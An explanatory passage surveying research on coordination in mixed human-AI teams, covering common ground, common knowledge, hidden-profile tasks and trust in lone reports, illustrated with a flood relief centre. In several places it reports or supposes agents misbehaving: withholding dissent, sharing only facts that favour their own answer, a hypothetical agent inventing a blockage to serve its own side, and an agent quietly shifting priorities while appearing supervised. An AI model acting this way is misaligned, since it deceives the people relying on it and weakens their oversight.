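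The 2025 competition doesn't fill the gap. Eleven teams registered and four submitted entries, all for wildfire fighting or cybersecurity, so the two years have no track in common. The best wildfire entries did about as well as the best simple rule. In 2026, the organisers added a wildfire track with all three kinds of openness, in which the agents' range and suppressant capacity could change, but nobody entered it. (PLATO's authors all helped to write the competition report, and they tested PLATO on the competition's wildfire simulation.)

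Replanning also depends on noticing that something has changed. A new passenger is easy to notice, but engine trouble on a boat may not trigger a new plan until someone reports it.

### Working with a stranger

A group may be able to add a newcomer without knowing how it will behave. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with such a partner without having agreed on anything beforehand. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) gives the example of a robot footballer that joins an established team without being told its tactics. The robot could compare its teammates' movements with the plays in a playbook, choose the closest match and take up its own role in that play. In the related but stricter field of zero-shot coordination, agents must work well together from their first meeting.

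Albrecht and Stone also describe type-based reasoning, which works like the routing agent's list of dry-weather and flood modes in the last section. The agent gives each possible behaviour, or type, a probability and updates the probabilities after every action it observes. It then plans the best response to the partner it expects. It can also choose actions partly to learn about its partner. For example, the dispatcher could offer the charity's agent a minor care-home run early on, when a refusal would do little harm.

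An incomplete list made the routing agent switch back and forth between wrong descriptions, but it can also make an agent confident in a single wrong description. Suppose the dispatcher considers two equally likely types: a "registered families first" agent, which accepts 20% of care-home runs, and a "nearest job first" agent, which accepts 60%. The charity's agent actually accepts every run in daylight and none after dark. If it accepts ten runs in the afternoon, "nearest job first" becomes 59,049 times as likely as the alternative. The dispatcher is then almost certain of that type and expects the agent to accept 60% of runs that night, when it will accept none.

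The method makes this mistake because it only compares the types with one another. Albrecht and Stone therefore discuss testing each type on its own. A "nearest job first" agent would accept ten runs in a row only 0.6% of the time, so this test would probably reject that type too and alert the dispatcher that the list is incomplete.

### ConventionPlay: when to lead and when to follow

Always adapting to the partner can also produce poor results. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares the problem to two strangers who share several languages. If one goes along with the first language the other tries, they may never discover that they both speak another one better.

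The paper treats each language as a convention, which it defines by how well strategies score together. When two strategies belong to the same convention, their joint score is at most a small amount ε below the lower of the scores that each gets with a copy of itself. When they belong to different conventions, their joint score is at least δ below that lower score, where δ is larger than ε.

ConventionPlay trains agents in three stages. The first produces agents that each stick to one convention. The second produces followers that can adapt, but only within a limited set of conventions. The final agent trains with both groups, so it has to find out what each partner can do. It tries to move the partner to a better convention, continues if the partner responds, and otherwise adopts the partner's convention.

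Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a repeated matching game and in a game where two players must meet at one of several landmarks. They measured efficiency as the pair's score divided by the best possible score with that partner. When some landmarks were worth more than others and the partner could adapt, ConventionPlay reached 88.8% efficiency, compared with 81.1% for the best rival method. When all landmarks were worth the same, leading had no benefit, and all the methods reached between 98% and 99%.

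In the matching game with unequal payoffs, however, ConventionPlay scored 60.4% when paired with a copy of itself, the lowest score of the four methods. Both copies may have been trying to lead, but the paper doesn't investigate this. All the partners were simulated, and both players always received the same reward. The results therefore don't show whether the county's agents could steer the charity's agent, which has different priorities.

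### What happens with real people

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) is an early study that trained agents to work with strangers and tested them with real people. It used a version of Overcooked, the cooking game from the last section. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves tend to do badly with anyone else, so the researchers first built a varied population of training partners. They trained 32 agents from different random starting points, which gave the agents different arbitrary habits. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each to represent different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to work well with all 96 partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play.

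In the experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered the most soup, and participants preferred it to all the main alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play. When the new agent was trained without less skilled partners, deliveries in games with a software imitation of a human player fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Real participants often stood still, which an agent trained only with experts would rarely have encountered in training.

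A population of this kind can represent differences in skill and arbitrary habits, such as which way to step around a partner, but not a preference that none of its members has.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. In one kitchen, onion soup is the quickest way to score, so every partner in the training population learns to make it. A person who dislikes onions may reasonably use only tomatoes, but an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play spoils that person's soup.

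Populations can also be less varied than they look. *PopGen* (2026) reports that partners trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play mostly ended up fetching onions. In two of its test games, agents trained with these partners scored zero with their worst new partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists some ways researchers have tried to add variety, including random extra rewards that give each partner its own bias and generative models that can produce any number of partners.

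Later experiments with people have also found gains. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 participants played four-minute rounds with three agents. Teams scored higher with the agent that modelled its partner's strategy than with either of the others, and participants trusted it more than an agent trained simply to do well with a whole population of partners.

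Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the game's kitchen layouts as well as the partners during training. Their agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some ability to anticipate the partner. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five other methods, and participants rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained on the two kitchens used in the test, but four of the other methods had.

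Partners used for one of the losing methods varied more in their behavior than the winning method's partners did (0.43 against 0.30 on the paper's own measure), so partner variety alone doesn't explain this result. The varied kitchens and the prediction task may have mattered more, though Zhang and colleagues still expect a more diverse population to help.

Tests with people are expensive, so researchers often use cheaper substitutes. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which included 40 human participants, distinguishes four kinds of test partner: agents from the same training run, independently trained agents, software that imitates human play, and real people. Success with one kind doesn't guarantee success with the next. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gave simulated partners human-like limits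 on perception and movement. These partners behaved broadly like real players but varied less. A study testing whether agents rank the same way with people as with these partners is still to come.

The human experiments also tested only a small part of openness. Each game paired one person with one agent for a few minutes, with a fixed goal and nobody joining or leaving. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) came closer to an open setting by replacing the partner's policy halfway through a game, but that test used a software partner rather than a person.

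## How common ground is built and renewed

Members of a working group can learn about a new partner by watching it, as the agents in the last section did, but they can also ask questions and check the answers. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that saying something in conversation isn't enough to make it part of common ground, because the listener may have misheard or misunderstood. Both sides also need evidence that the listener understood.

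### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person puts something forward, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Suppose the dispatcher at the relief centre radios a driver to take insulin to the school on Mill Lane. The driver may not notice the call, may miss some of the words, or may not know which school she means. If he asks whether it is the primary school, she confirms it, and he then asks which gate to use, she has good evidence that he has understood, because he would have no reason to ask about the gate if he didn't know where he was going.

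Silence is weaker evidence, because a driver who had misheard without realising it would also say nothing. So people look for positive signs, such as a nod, an "uh-huh", continued attention or a next remark that fits. A fitting reply shows that the last message got through and also starts the next contribution, so people don't have to keep acknowledging each other's acknowledgements forever.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both sides believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. A nod is enough for gossip, but people take more care over exact details. In calls to a British telephone directory service, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Partners can also have different standards. A father teaching a five-year-old a game may keep checking long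 after the child thinks he has understood. A medic dictating a dose to the supplies agent might reasonably do the same.

People also try to minimize the total work for both sides, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. It often takes less work to offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it than to compose a perfect one.

### How the medium changes the cost

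The effort each step takes depends on the medium. The table compares three ways of sending a message, using some of the kinds of effort that Clark and Brennan list.

| Step | Face to face | Telephone | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting attention | Speak or catch someone's eye | Dial and check who has answered | Find the address; the message may sit unread |
| Presenting | Quick, but long pauses cause confusion | The same | Slower to type, with time to plan and revise |
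| Showing understanding | Nod, point or say "uh-huh" at the right moment | Say "uh-huh", but no gestures | Send another message, perhaps hours later |
| Repairing a mistake | Immediate and cheap | Immediate and cheap | Slow, so writers try to prevent mistakes |
| Looking back | Only from memory | Only from memory | Reread the message |

Because each exchange by email takes time and effort, people send more at once. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, notes that they ground larger chunks in email and letters than in speech. But a mistake near the start of a long message can spoil everything after it before anyone can object.

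An AI agent can write a page in seconds, but a person still needs several minutes to read it, so long messages take the sender almost no effort and shift the work to the reader. An agent's instant "understood" is also weak evidence that it understood, because it might have sent the same reply if it had misunderstood. The dispatcher learns more from seeing which school appears on the routing agent's map.

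The two-phase model comes from the study of conversation and may not fit all practical work. *Reconsidering Common Ground* describes the difficulties researchers had when they used it to analyse a recorded operation in which surgeons used a camera inside the patient's abdomen.

### What joint activity requires

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extend the theory from conversation to other shared work, with examples from relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They argue that joint activity depends on a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support coordination. Members agree to accept some setbacks to their own immediate goals, try to repair lost common ground, and tell the others before they drop out.

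Their example is a two-car convoy. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. She has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid shortcuts that might lose him. If a friend arranges the convoy for them, neither can be sure what the other has agreed to. When Alice turns into a side street, Bob may decide she is lost and leave. The charity's agent could cause similar trouble at the relief centre if a county manager tells the dispatcher that "the charity is on board" and nobody confirms it with the agent.

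Members must also be able to predict one another and to redirect one another when conditions change, which Klein and colleagues call interpredictability and directability. Both depend on common ground. For example, a relay runner only needs to say "stick" for the next runner to reach back for the baton, because they have practised the handover.

Common ground wears away even while people work well together. Members see different data, interpret it differently, and may not know how busy the others are. Klein and colleagues conclude that no amount of documentation can prevent this, so a group has to keep finding and repairing gaps in its common ground.

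### When each side thinks the other knows

Klein and colleagues saw one kind of failure so often in the cases they examined that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The second person doesn't know that he is supposed to know it, so he doesn't ask, and the first takes the lack of a question as a sign that the second knows.

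One example is a flight from Dallas to Miami. An airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and rerouted the plane, with the agreement of the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next centre didn't have complete weather data and put the plane back on its original route. The captain assumed that the controllers knew about the storms, so he accepted. The dispatcher had about 30 other planes to look after and thought the matter was settled. The storms trapped the plane, which circled until it ran low on fuel and then had to fly through them to land.

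Everyone in this case had communicated with someone. The mistake was to assume that a message had been understood because it had been sent or because someone had agreed to it. Klein and colleagues describe a ladder with four rungs, on which the recipient notices a message, takes in its contents, understands it and acts on it. It is usually safe to infer a lower rung from a higher one, since someone who acts correctly on a message has probably read it, but inferring upward is risky because a person can receive a message without understanding it.

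Asking people to report back may not reveal a misunderstanding. In another example, Gary Klein asked a colleague to send another speaker the "presentation" he had given in Scotland. She sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, because she took the word to mean the slide file. Klein and colleagues doubt that she would have reported exactly what she had sent, since she had no reason to think anything was missing. They think Klein should have explained that he wanted the speaker to repeat the whole session. An instruction to the routing agent could likewise explain that the insulin must arrive by noon because the patient's next dose is due then. If the road closes, the agent can then tell that a detour with an afternoon delivery would be too late.

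### Automation that changes without warning

Automated systems can cause the same breakdown. In a cockpit simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, pilots entered altitude limits for their approach to one runway. Air traffic control then assigned another runway. When the pilots entered the change, the software deleted the limits, even though the limits still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. A human co-pilot would have assumed the limits still held. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed, and 12 of the 14 who did couldn't recover in time.

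Klein and colleagues list what automation needs to do to be a "team player", and several of their requirements concern change. An agent should show its current goals and what it is about to do, and make clear when it has finished or abandoned a task. It should help renegotiate goals when the situation changes, which requires it to represent its goals in a form that people can question and revise. People should also be able to tighten or loosen its limits while it is running.

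These requirements can conflict. An agent that adapts more freely is harder to predict, and people may be reluctant to change how they work around it. Every signal about a change also takes attention. Klein and colleagues cite aviation accidents in which interruptions, such as controllers' requests during a checklist, contributed to pilots missing critical steps. The routing agent should probably tell the dispatcher that the bridge has closed, but needn't report each two-minute detour.

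In 2004, they expected agents to be, at best, team members in the way a young child can be, taking language literally and missing nuance. Today's agents handle language much better, but that doesn't remove the problem in the cockpit, because the pilots were mistaken about which earlier instructions still applied after a change of plan.

### Why common ground is never complete

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) distinguishes several levels of group knowledge. Someone in the group may know a fact, everyone may know it, or everyone may know that everyone knows it. The fact is common knowledge only if this sequence continues without end.

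Whether people know that others share their knowledge can affect what they do. Suppose two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes, because each realises that a child who saw a clean forehead would have said yes the first time. If he had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing useful. Similarly, announcing the new evacuation priority publicly does more than sending each member the same message privately, because it also shows everyone that the others have heard.

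But messages can't always reproduce the effect of a public announcement. Halpern and Moses show this with the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals are camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but neither will risk attacking alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends a messenger proposing an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. General B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B does, so A won't attack yet. B realises this and won't attack either. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives, so A now knows that B has the plan. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement got through, and if it didn't, A still won't attack. A then confirms receiving the acknowledgement. B now knows that A received it, but A doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. If it didn't, B still can't tell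 whether A received the acknowledgement, so B won't attack.

Sending more messages doesn't help. Suppose there were some smallest number of delivered messages after which both generals would attack. The general who sent the last one can't tell whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would also have to attack without receiving it. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So either the generals would attack without exchanging any messages, or no number of messages is enough.

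Reliable delivery isn't enough for common knowledge either. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) considers a message that always arrives after either one or two seconds, but whose recipient doesn't know when it was sent. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes longer to establish, so the endless series is never complete. Under the strict definition, nothing new said in an online meeting could become common knowledge, because of delays on the internet connection.

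People do coordinate after online meetings, so Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition that doesn't require everyone to know at the same instant. It is based on what the sender knows when sending the message and what the recipient knows when receiving it. This works when both know the message will arrive in time, even if they don't know exactly when.

### Common p-belief: how sure is sure enough

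When messages may fail, members can settle for high probability instead of certainty. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) defined common p-belief. A fact meets this standard if every member gives it a probability of p or more, gives the same minimum probability to the claim that all members do so, and so on without end. To check this without going through every level, it is enough to find an event that has happened and that, whenever it happens, makes everyone believe with probability at least p both that it has happened and that the fact is true.

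Suppose the dispatcher wants the county's trucks to meet the charity's boats at the landing place. She sends the charity's agent one message, and only if the landing is clear. The message has a 90% chance of arriving. They have agreed that the trucks leave once she has sent it and the boats leave once it arrives. If it arrives, both are certain that the landing is clear. The agent is also certain that the trucks are coming, and the dispatcher is 90% sure that the agent has the message. So whenever the message arrives, both believe with probability at least 90% that it has arrived. This makes the clear landing a common 0.9-belief, though it isn't common knowledge.

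The right value of p, like the grounding criterion, depends on the purpose. Whether 90% is enough here depends on how much time a mistake would waste. If a successful meeting saves two hours and a wasted truck journey loses six, the expected gain from sending the trucks is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 hours, and the dispatcher would break even at 75% confidence. If a wasted journey lost 20 hours, she would need to be about 91% sure, so a single message would not quite be enough. Sending the message over two independent channels, each 90% reliable, would raise her confidence to 99%.

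Adding confirmations can move the uncertainty without removing it. Suppose both sides' software acknowledges every message, including acknowledgements, until one fails to arrive. One side is then left waiting for a reply. Either its last message failed (a 10% chance), or that message arrived and the reply failed (a 9% chance). The probability that its last message arrived is therefore 9/19, or about 47%. This uncertainty does no harm if both sides act on the first message, but it can stop them from acting if their rule depends on the last one. Economists study a similar problem called the electronic mail game. Gonczarowski and Moses note that in this game, even close approximations of common knowledge don't have the usual consequences of common knowledge.

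### What a mixed group has to share

Klein and colleagues found that the most important knowledge for team members to share includes one another's roles, skills, routines, goals and current workload. A changing group of people and agents also needs a shared understanding of the state of the world, who knows what and which rules apply.

| What members share | Example from day one | How it goes stale | How to renew it |
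|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Food comes first | The priority changes, but an agent keeps the old one in its instructions | Announce the change and the reason to everyone together |
| State of the world | The east bridge is open | The road floods, and members see different reports | Give the time of each report; check before an irreversible step |
| Roles and abilities | The routing agent plans all journeys | The charity brings its own boats, or an update changes what an agent can do | Restate who does what after each arrival, departure or update |
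| Who knows what | The medic knows which patients need insulin | She goes off shift, or nobody reads her note | Name a new contact and have that person confirm |
| Current rules | The supplies agent holds loads until the dispatcher confirms | The reason for the rule disappears, or a newcomer never learns it | Date each rule, name its owner and withdraw old versions |

Members have to renew these items in different ways. Anyone with access to a camera can check whether the bridge is open, but to find out whether evacuation still comes before food, members have to ask someone with the authority to decide. Knowledge of who knows what is especially easy to lose because the facts themselves may not have changed. For example, the insulin patient still needs insulin after the medic goes home, but the group may no longer know whom to ask about it.

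Checking can grow quickly with the size of the group. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six members form 15 pairs and sixteen form 120. If every pair had to confirm each change separately, growing from six members to sixteen would increase the work eightfold. This is an upper limit because some members don't depend on each other; the medic, for example, may never need to know which pump the boat crew uses.

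A shared record can reduce this work considerably. Each member posts a change once and follows one board instead of five or fifteen separate conversations. Halpern and Moses describe an ideal version in which computer processors share a memory and everything they know comes from its contents. All levels of group knowledge are then the same, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge.

A board at the relief centre comes close to this only if members check the current version before they act, know that the others do too, and understand the entries in the same way. It works well for simple facts, such as which truck has left. But if an entry reads "landing cleared", the county may think the landing place is reserved for the care home, while the charity thinks someone has removed the debris. Neither sees any reason to ask, so the board has replaced a conversation that might have exposed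 the disagreement. Asking members which boat they expect to land first will probably reveal the problem, but asking whether they have read the entry won't.

### Shared mental models and team situation awareness

Research on teams uses a related idea, situation awareness, to describe what members expect. It has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Team situation awareness means that members' perceptions, interpretations and projections agree closely enough for them to coordinate. At the relief centre, the dispatcher and the routing agent might both see that the river has risen 20 centimetres, understand that this threatens the low road and expect the road to flood by four o'clock.

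According to Lou and colleagues, teams maintain common ground mainly through shared mental models, the members' organised understanding of their tasks, roles, equipment and likely problems. Teams develop these models through training, briefings and working together. When the models match, members can anticipate what the others will need without much discussion. The models don't have to match completely, since a medic and a driver need to know different things.

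As in the weak-bridge example, a person's corrections to an agent can become outdated. Lou and colleagues argue that repeated updating can widen the differences between the person and the agent. The agent may revise its plan faster than the person can follow. Early steps also limit later ones, and people may be less likely to question the original interpretation after a series of results that each look reasonable.

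Suppose the dispatcher asks the routing agent to evacuate the most vulnerable people first, and the agent takes this to mean the oldest. It starts with the care home, which she approves. It then assigns seats by age, and she approves the list too because the names at the top look right. With each approval, the two seem to agree more and the agent has more reason to keep its interpretation, even though they understand "vulnerable" differently. She discovers this only after most of the seats have gone, when she finds a 40-year-old who needs dialysis near the bottom of the list.

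Lou and colleagues also argue that people can share an accurate picture of the situation and still lose control of it, which they call oversight decoupling. The dispatcher may know where every truck is and what it is carrying, but not that the routing agent has begun to trade speed for fuel savings. Because the routes still look sensible, she may believe she is supervising the agent effectively.

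One response, which Lou and colleagues call projection congruence, is to compare what people and agents expect to happen next and how they rank competing goals. Lou and colleagues also propose that an agent should get new approval before it extends a plan beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly or delegates part of the work to another system.

### Testing common ground between a person and an AI

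*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measures how well people and an AI model build common ground. It adapts a puzzle that earlier researchers used with pairs of people. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker has 24 pieces, some of which look similar. The Helper has to explain through text chat which pieces to use and where to put them.

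The researchers paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Half the people played the Helper and half the Worker. In half the pairs in each group, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. The other Helpers had to rely on the chat. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces in different patterns, which gave them a chance to develop shared names for the pieces.

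Poelitz and colleagues counted exact solutions and words, and tracked how each side referred to the pieces. They also used another language model to label each message as a presentation, a clarification, a repair or an acceptance. If the pairs were building common ground as people do, they should have made fewer mistakes and used fewer words over time. Pairs without a shared view should have asked more questions and made more corrections to make up for it.

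Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles than pairs without it, but accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles in either condition. Pairs without the shared view used about as many words but made fewer clarifications and repairs, even though they had more need to check.

In the chat logs, one person asked whether a placement was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people stopped asking for clarification because the model didn't build on their questions.

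People also did most of the adapting. With a shared view, human Helpers used fewer words as the puzzles went on, but the model kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". When the model was the Worker, it had access to identification numbers for the pieces and mentioned them in its messages. Some people began using these numbers too, which made communication more precise but meant they had to remember which number belonged to which piece.

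GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared, so current agents may not fail in the same ways. Poelitz and colleagues limit their findings to that model and warn that other prompts or interfaces could produce different results. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and compared them with pairs of people from earlier research, not with a new human control group. Each person also worked with a single AI in fixed roles, so the experiment doesn't test how a larger group renews common ground when members or goals change.

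## Pooling what each member knows

In the puzzle experiment, the Helper saw the whole pattern and the Worker saw none of it. In most working groups, every member knows something the others don't, and some of what they believe is wrong or out of date. The group has to combine this information before it acts.

Suppose a boat driver at the relief centre sees that a post at the landing place is loose. For this to change where the care-home boat lands, he has to recognise that it matters and tell the dispatcher, and she has to believe him and change the order. He may think posts always wobble, or mention it only to another driver. The dispatcher may trust yesterday's inspection instead, or believe him and still leave the order as it is. In all four cases the boat goes to the same unsafe landing place, so nobody can tell from the result alone which step failed. The chance of failure also grows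 with each step. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a fact gets through all four about 66% of the time. If a decision depends on two such facts, both get through only about 43% of the time.

Members can also lose information by passing on their conclusions instead of their facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing by sharing these estimates, but they can tell whether the connectors match if they share the types. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Estimates fail when facts matter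 only in combination, but they were enough in another task, where three agents had independent sensor readings of the same machine.

### A case where the shared facts mislead

Psychologists have studied this problem since 1985 with hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, but each member also has private facts that together show another option is better. Nobody knows which of their facts the others lack.

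*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses a case in which four members choose where to send evacuees.

| Destination | What all four know | What only one member knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | It is across a bridge; hotels are ready with supplies | A: the river is just below the bridge. B: a dam upstream will release water in a minute |
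| East Town | It is through a tunnel; shelter and volunteers are waiting | C: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. D: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
| North Hill | It has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide blocks the trails; the school is usable but lacks privacy | Nothing further |

On the shared facts, North Hill looks worst. But a high river and a dam release together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the truck and the fire suggest that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves only the driveway to North Hill. It is hard to recognise which facts matter here. A river that is still below the bridge is no obstacle, and a dam release might be harmless if the river were low, so neither A nor B has an obvious reason to speak up.

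Shared facts are also more likely to come up. If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

People find these tasks difficult too. Li and colleagues gave three of them to human groups, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, also found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all of them. The groups with partial information talked much more about the facts they had in common.

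### How well groups of agents do

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested groups of four agents on hidden-profile choices between two options, in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups built on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups built on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

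Most of these groups would have done better to toss a coin, which would be right half the time, than to discuss the matter. The Mythos 5 result shows that the failure isn't inherent to groups of agents, but not that such groups now do better than people, because Anthropic tested no human groups and used different tasks from those in the human studies.

Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving people and GPT-4.1 agents the same three tasks. Discussion raised the agents' accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, while agents who had all the facts reached 73.3%. Discussion closed about 31% of this gap for the agents and 54% of the equivalent gap for the people. On HiddenBench, the full set of 65 tasks, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion and 80.7% with all the facts. All of these models are older than Mythos 5. Discussion also helped larger groups less. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35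 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups had different tasks.

To find out where the agents were failing, the researchers changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks.

| What the agents did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarised all disclosed facts each round | 24% | 71% |
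| Each agent gave one or two facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong; all then weighed the evidence and voted | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent posted everything it knew at the start | 93% | 98% |

Both models could nearly always combine the facts once they had been shared, so the main failure was in recognising which facts mattered and passing them on. Posting everything is practical when each agent has only a few sentences of information. An agent with a charity's whole filing system would overwhelm the other agents by doing so, and exchanging one or two facts is therefore probably the more useful pattern for real work.

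An agent may also think that the group is wrong and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out how much of this a group can survive. Suppose a few agents have the right answer and nearly everyone else is wrong. Let c be the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the probability that it then adopts that answer as its own. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement leads agents to the right answer. The correct minority grows if the corrections outweigh the conversions:

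(1 − c)γ > ca, which is the same as c < γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, as in one of the paper's simulations, discussion can rescue the group only if agents hide less than about 55% of their disagreements. Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing the answers agents gave the group with those they gave when told that nobody would see them. The further a group was above its threshold, the less it gained from discussion. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced the hiding. Models that reason at length before answering hid less but adopted the majority's view more readily, which lowered their threshold. They also tended to share the facts that supported their own answer and withhold the rest.

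### When one source lies

Believing every claim that only one member makes would help with hidden profiles, but some of those claims are wrong. In a companion experiment, Anthropic had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts with partly overlapping views. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

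The overlap lets the listener catch the liar. If two scouts report that the north road is slow and a third reports that it is fast, the third is probably wrong. The listener can then also discount the third scout's reports about roads nobody else has seen.

Anthropic compared the listeners with two fixed rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops a scout's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts identify it as the liar. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models fell to about 62% on the routing task, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally recovered more of the accuracy that "Learn who lies" gains over "Trust everyone". Contradictions were the only clue to who was lying, so the better models must have noticed them and used them to weigh the reports. The scouts were scripts, whereas people might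 lie only when it benefits them or change their story once someone doubts it.

### Why one level of trust can't fix both

Suppose the dispatcher is 80% sure, from what she has heard, that the landing place is usable. Then one agent, the charity's, reports that it is blocked. If she assumes such reports are right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 31% and she diverts the boats. If she assumes they are right 70% of the time, her confidence falls only to 63% and she carries on.

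The higher level of trust protects the boats if the agent has seen a sunken car in the water, but it also lets the agent invent a blockage to keep the landing place free for the charity's registered families. At the lower level, the dispatcher isn't fooled by the invented blockage but also ignores the warning about a real car. The message is identical in both cases, so no single level of trust handles both correctly. Anthropic similarly concluded from its two experiments that adjusting trust to fix either failure makes the other worse. The dispatcher therefore needs a way to tell the two cases apart.

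A source record could help by showing who observed a fact, when and how. Recording the time also keeps an honest but outdated report from looking like a lie. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), agents pass on facts with a tool that copies them word for word, and the software rejects any line that doesn't match the originals. This prevents distortion but can't show whether the original was true.

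Source labels can also mislead. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model reading notes of a discussion gave extra weight to facts labelled as known to many agents. The researchers had given the same fact to everyone, so the number of agents who knew it was no evidence of its importance. Removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points when the misleading facts were the shared ones. If five people at the relief centre repeat one radio bulletin, the record should count it as one observation.

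Always favoring rarely mentioned facts isn't a solution either. With one small model, notes that prioritized the rarest facts led to 88% accuracy on HiddenBench, against 51% for an ordinary summary of the evidence. But in HiddenBench, individual members hold the useful facts privately. When Imel and colleagues varied who had the useful facts and who had the misleading ones, prioritizing the rarest facts did no better on average than keeping facts at random (64.0% against 64.5%).

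A group can use its members' reputations to decide which lone reports to trust. This requires members to keep the same identity over time and somebody to check later which reports were true. Anthropic notes that agents currently arrive with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. In an open group, newcomers have no record, and an updated agent's old record may no longer apply. Anthropic also points to courts, which discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. The dispatcher could similarly ask for a photograph when the charity gains from the report, and refuse to let a majority vote settle a safety objection.

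Appointing a dissenter, as opposed to protecting one, has had mixed results. When Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to take an opposing stance, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 89% to 31% on the same three tasks. An agent told to object will do so whether or not it has evidence. It seems better to ask every member for a reason against the leading option, as in the exchange described above, because then nobody has to go against the group to give one.

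### How an AI teammate affects the people

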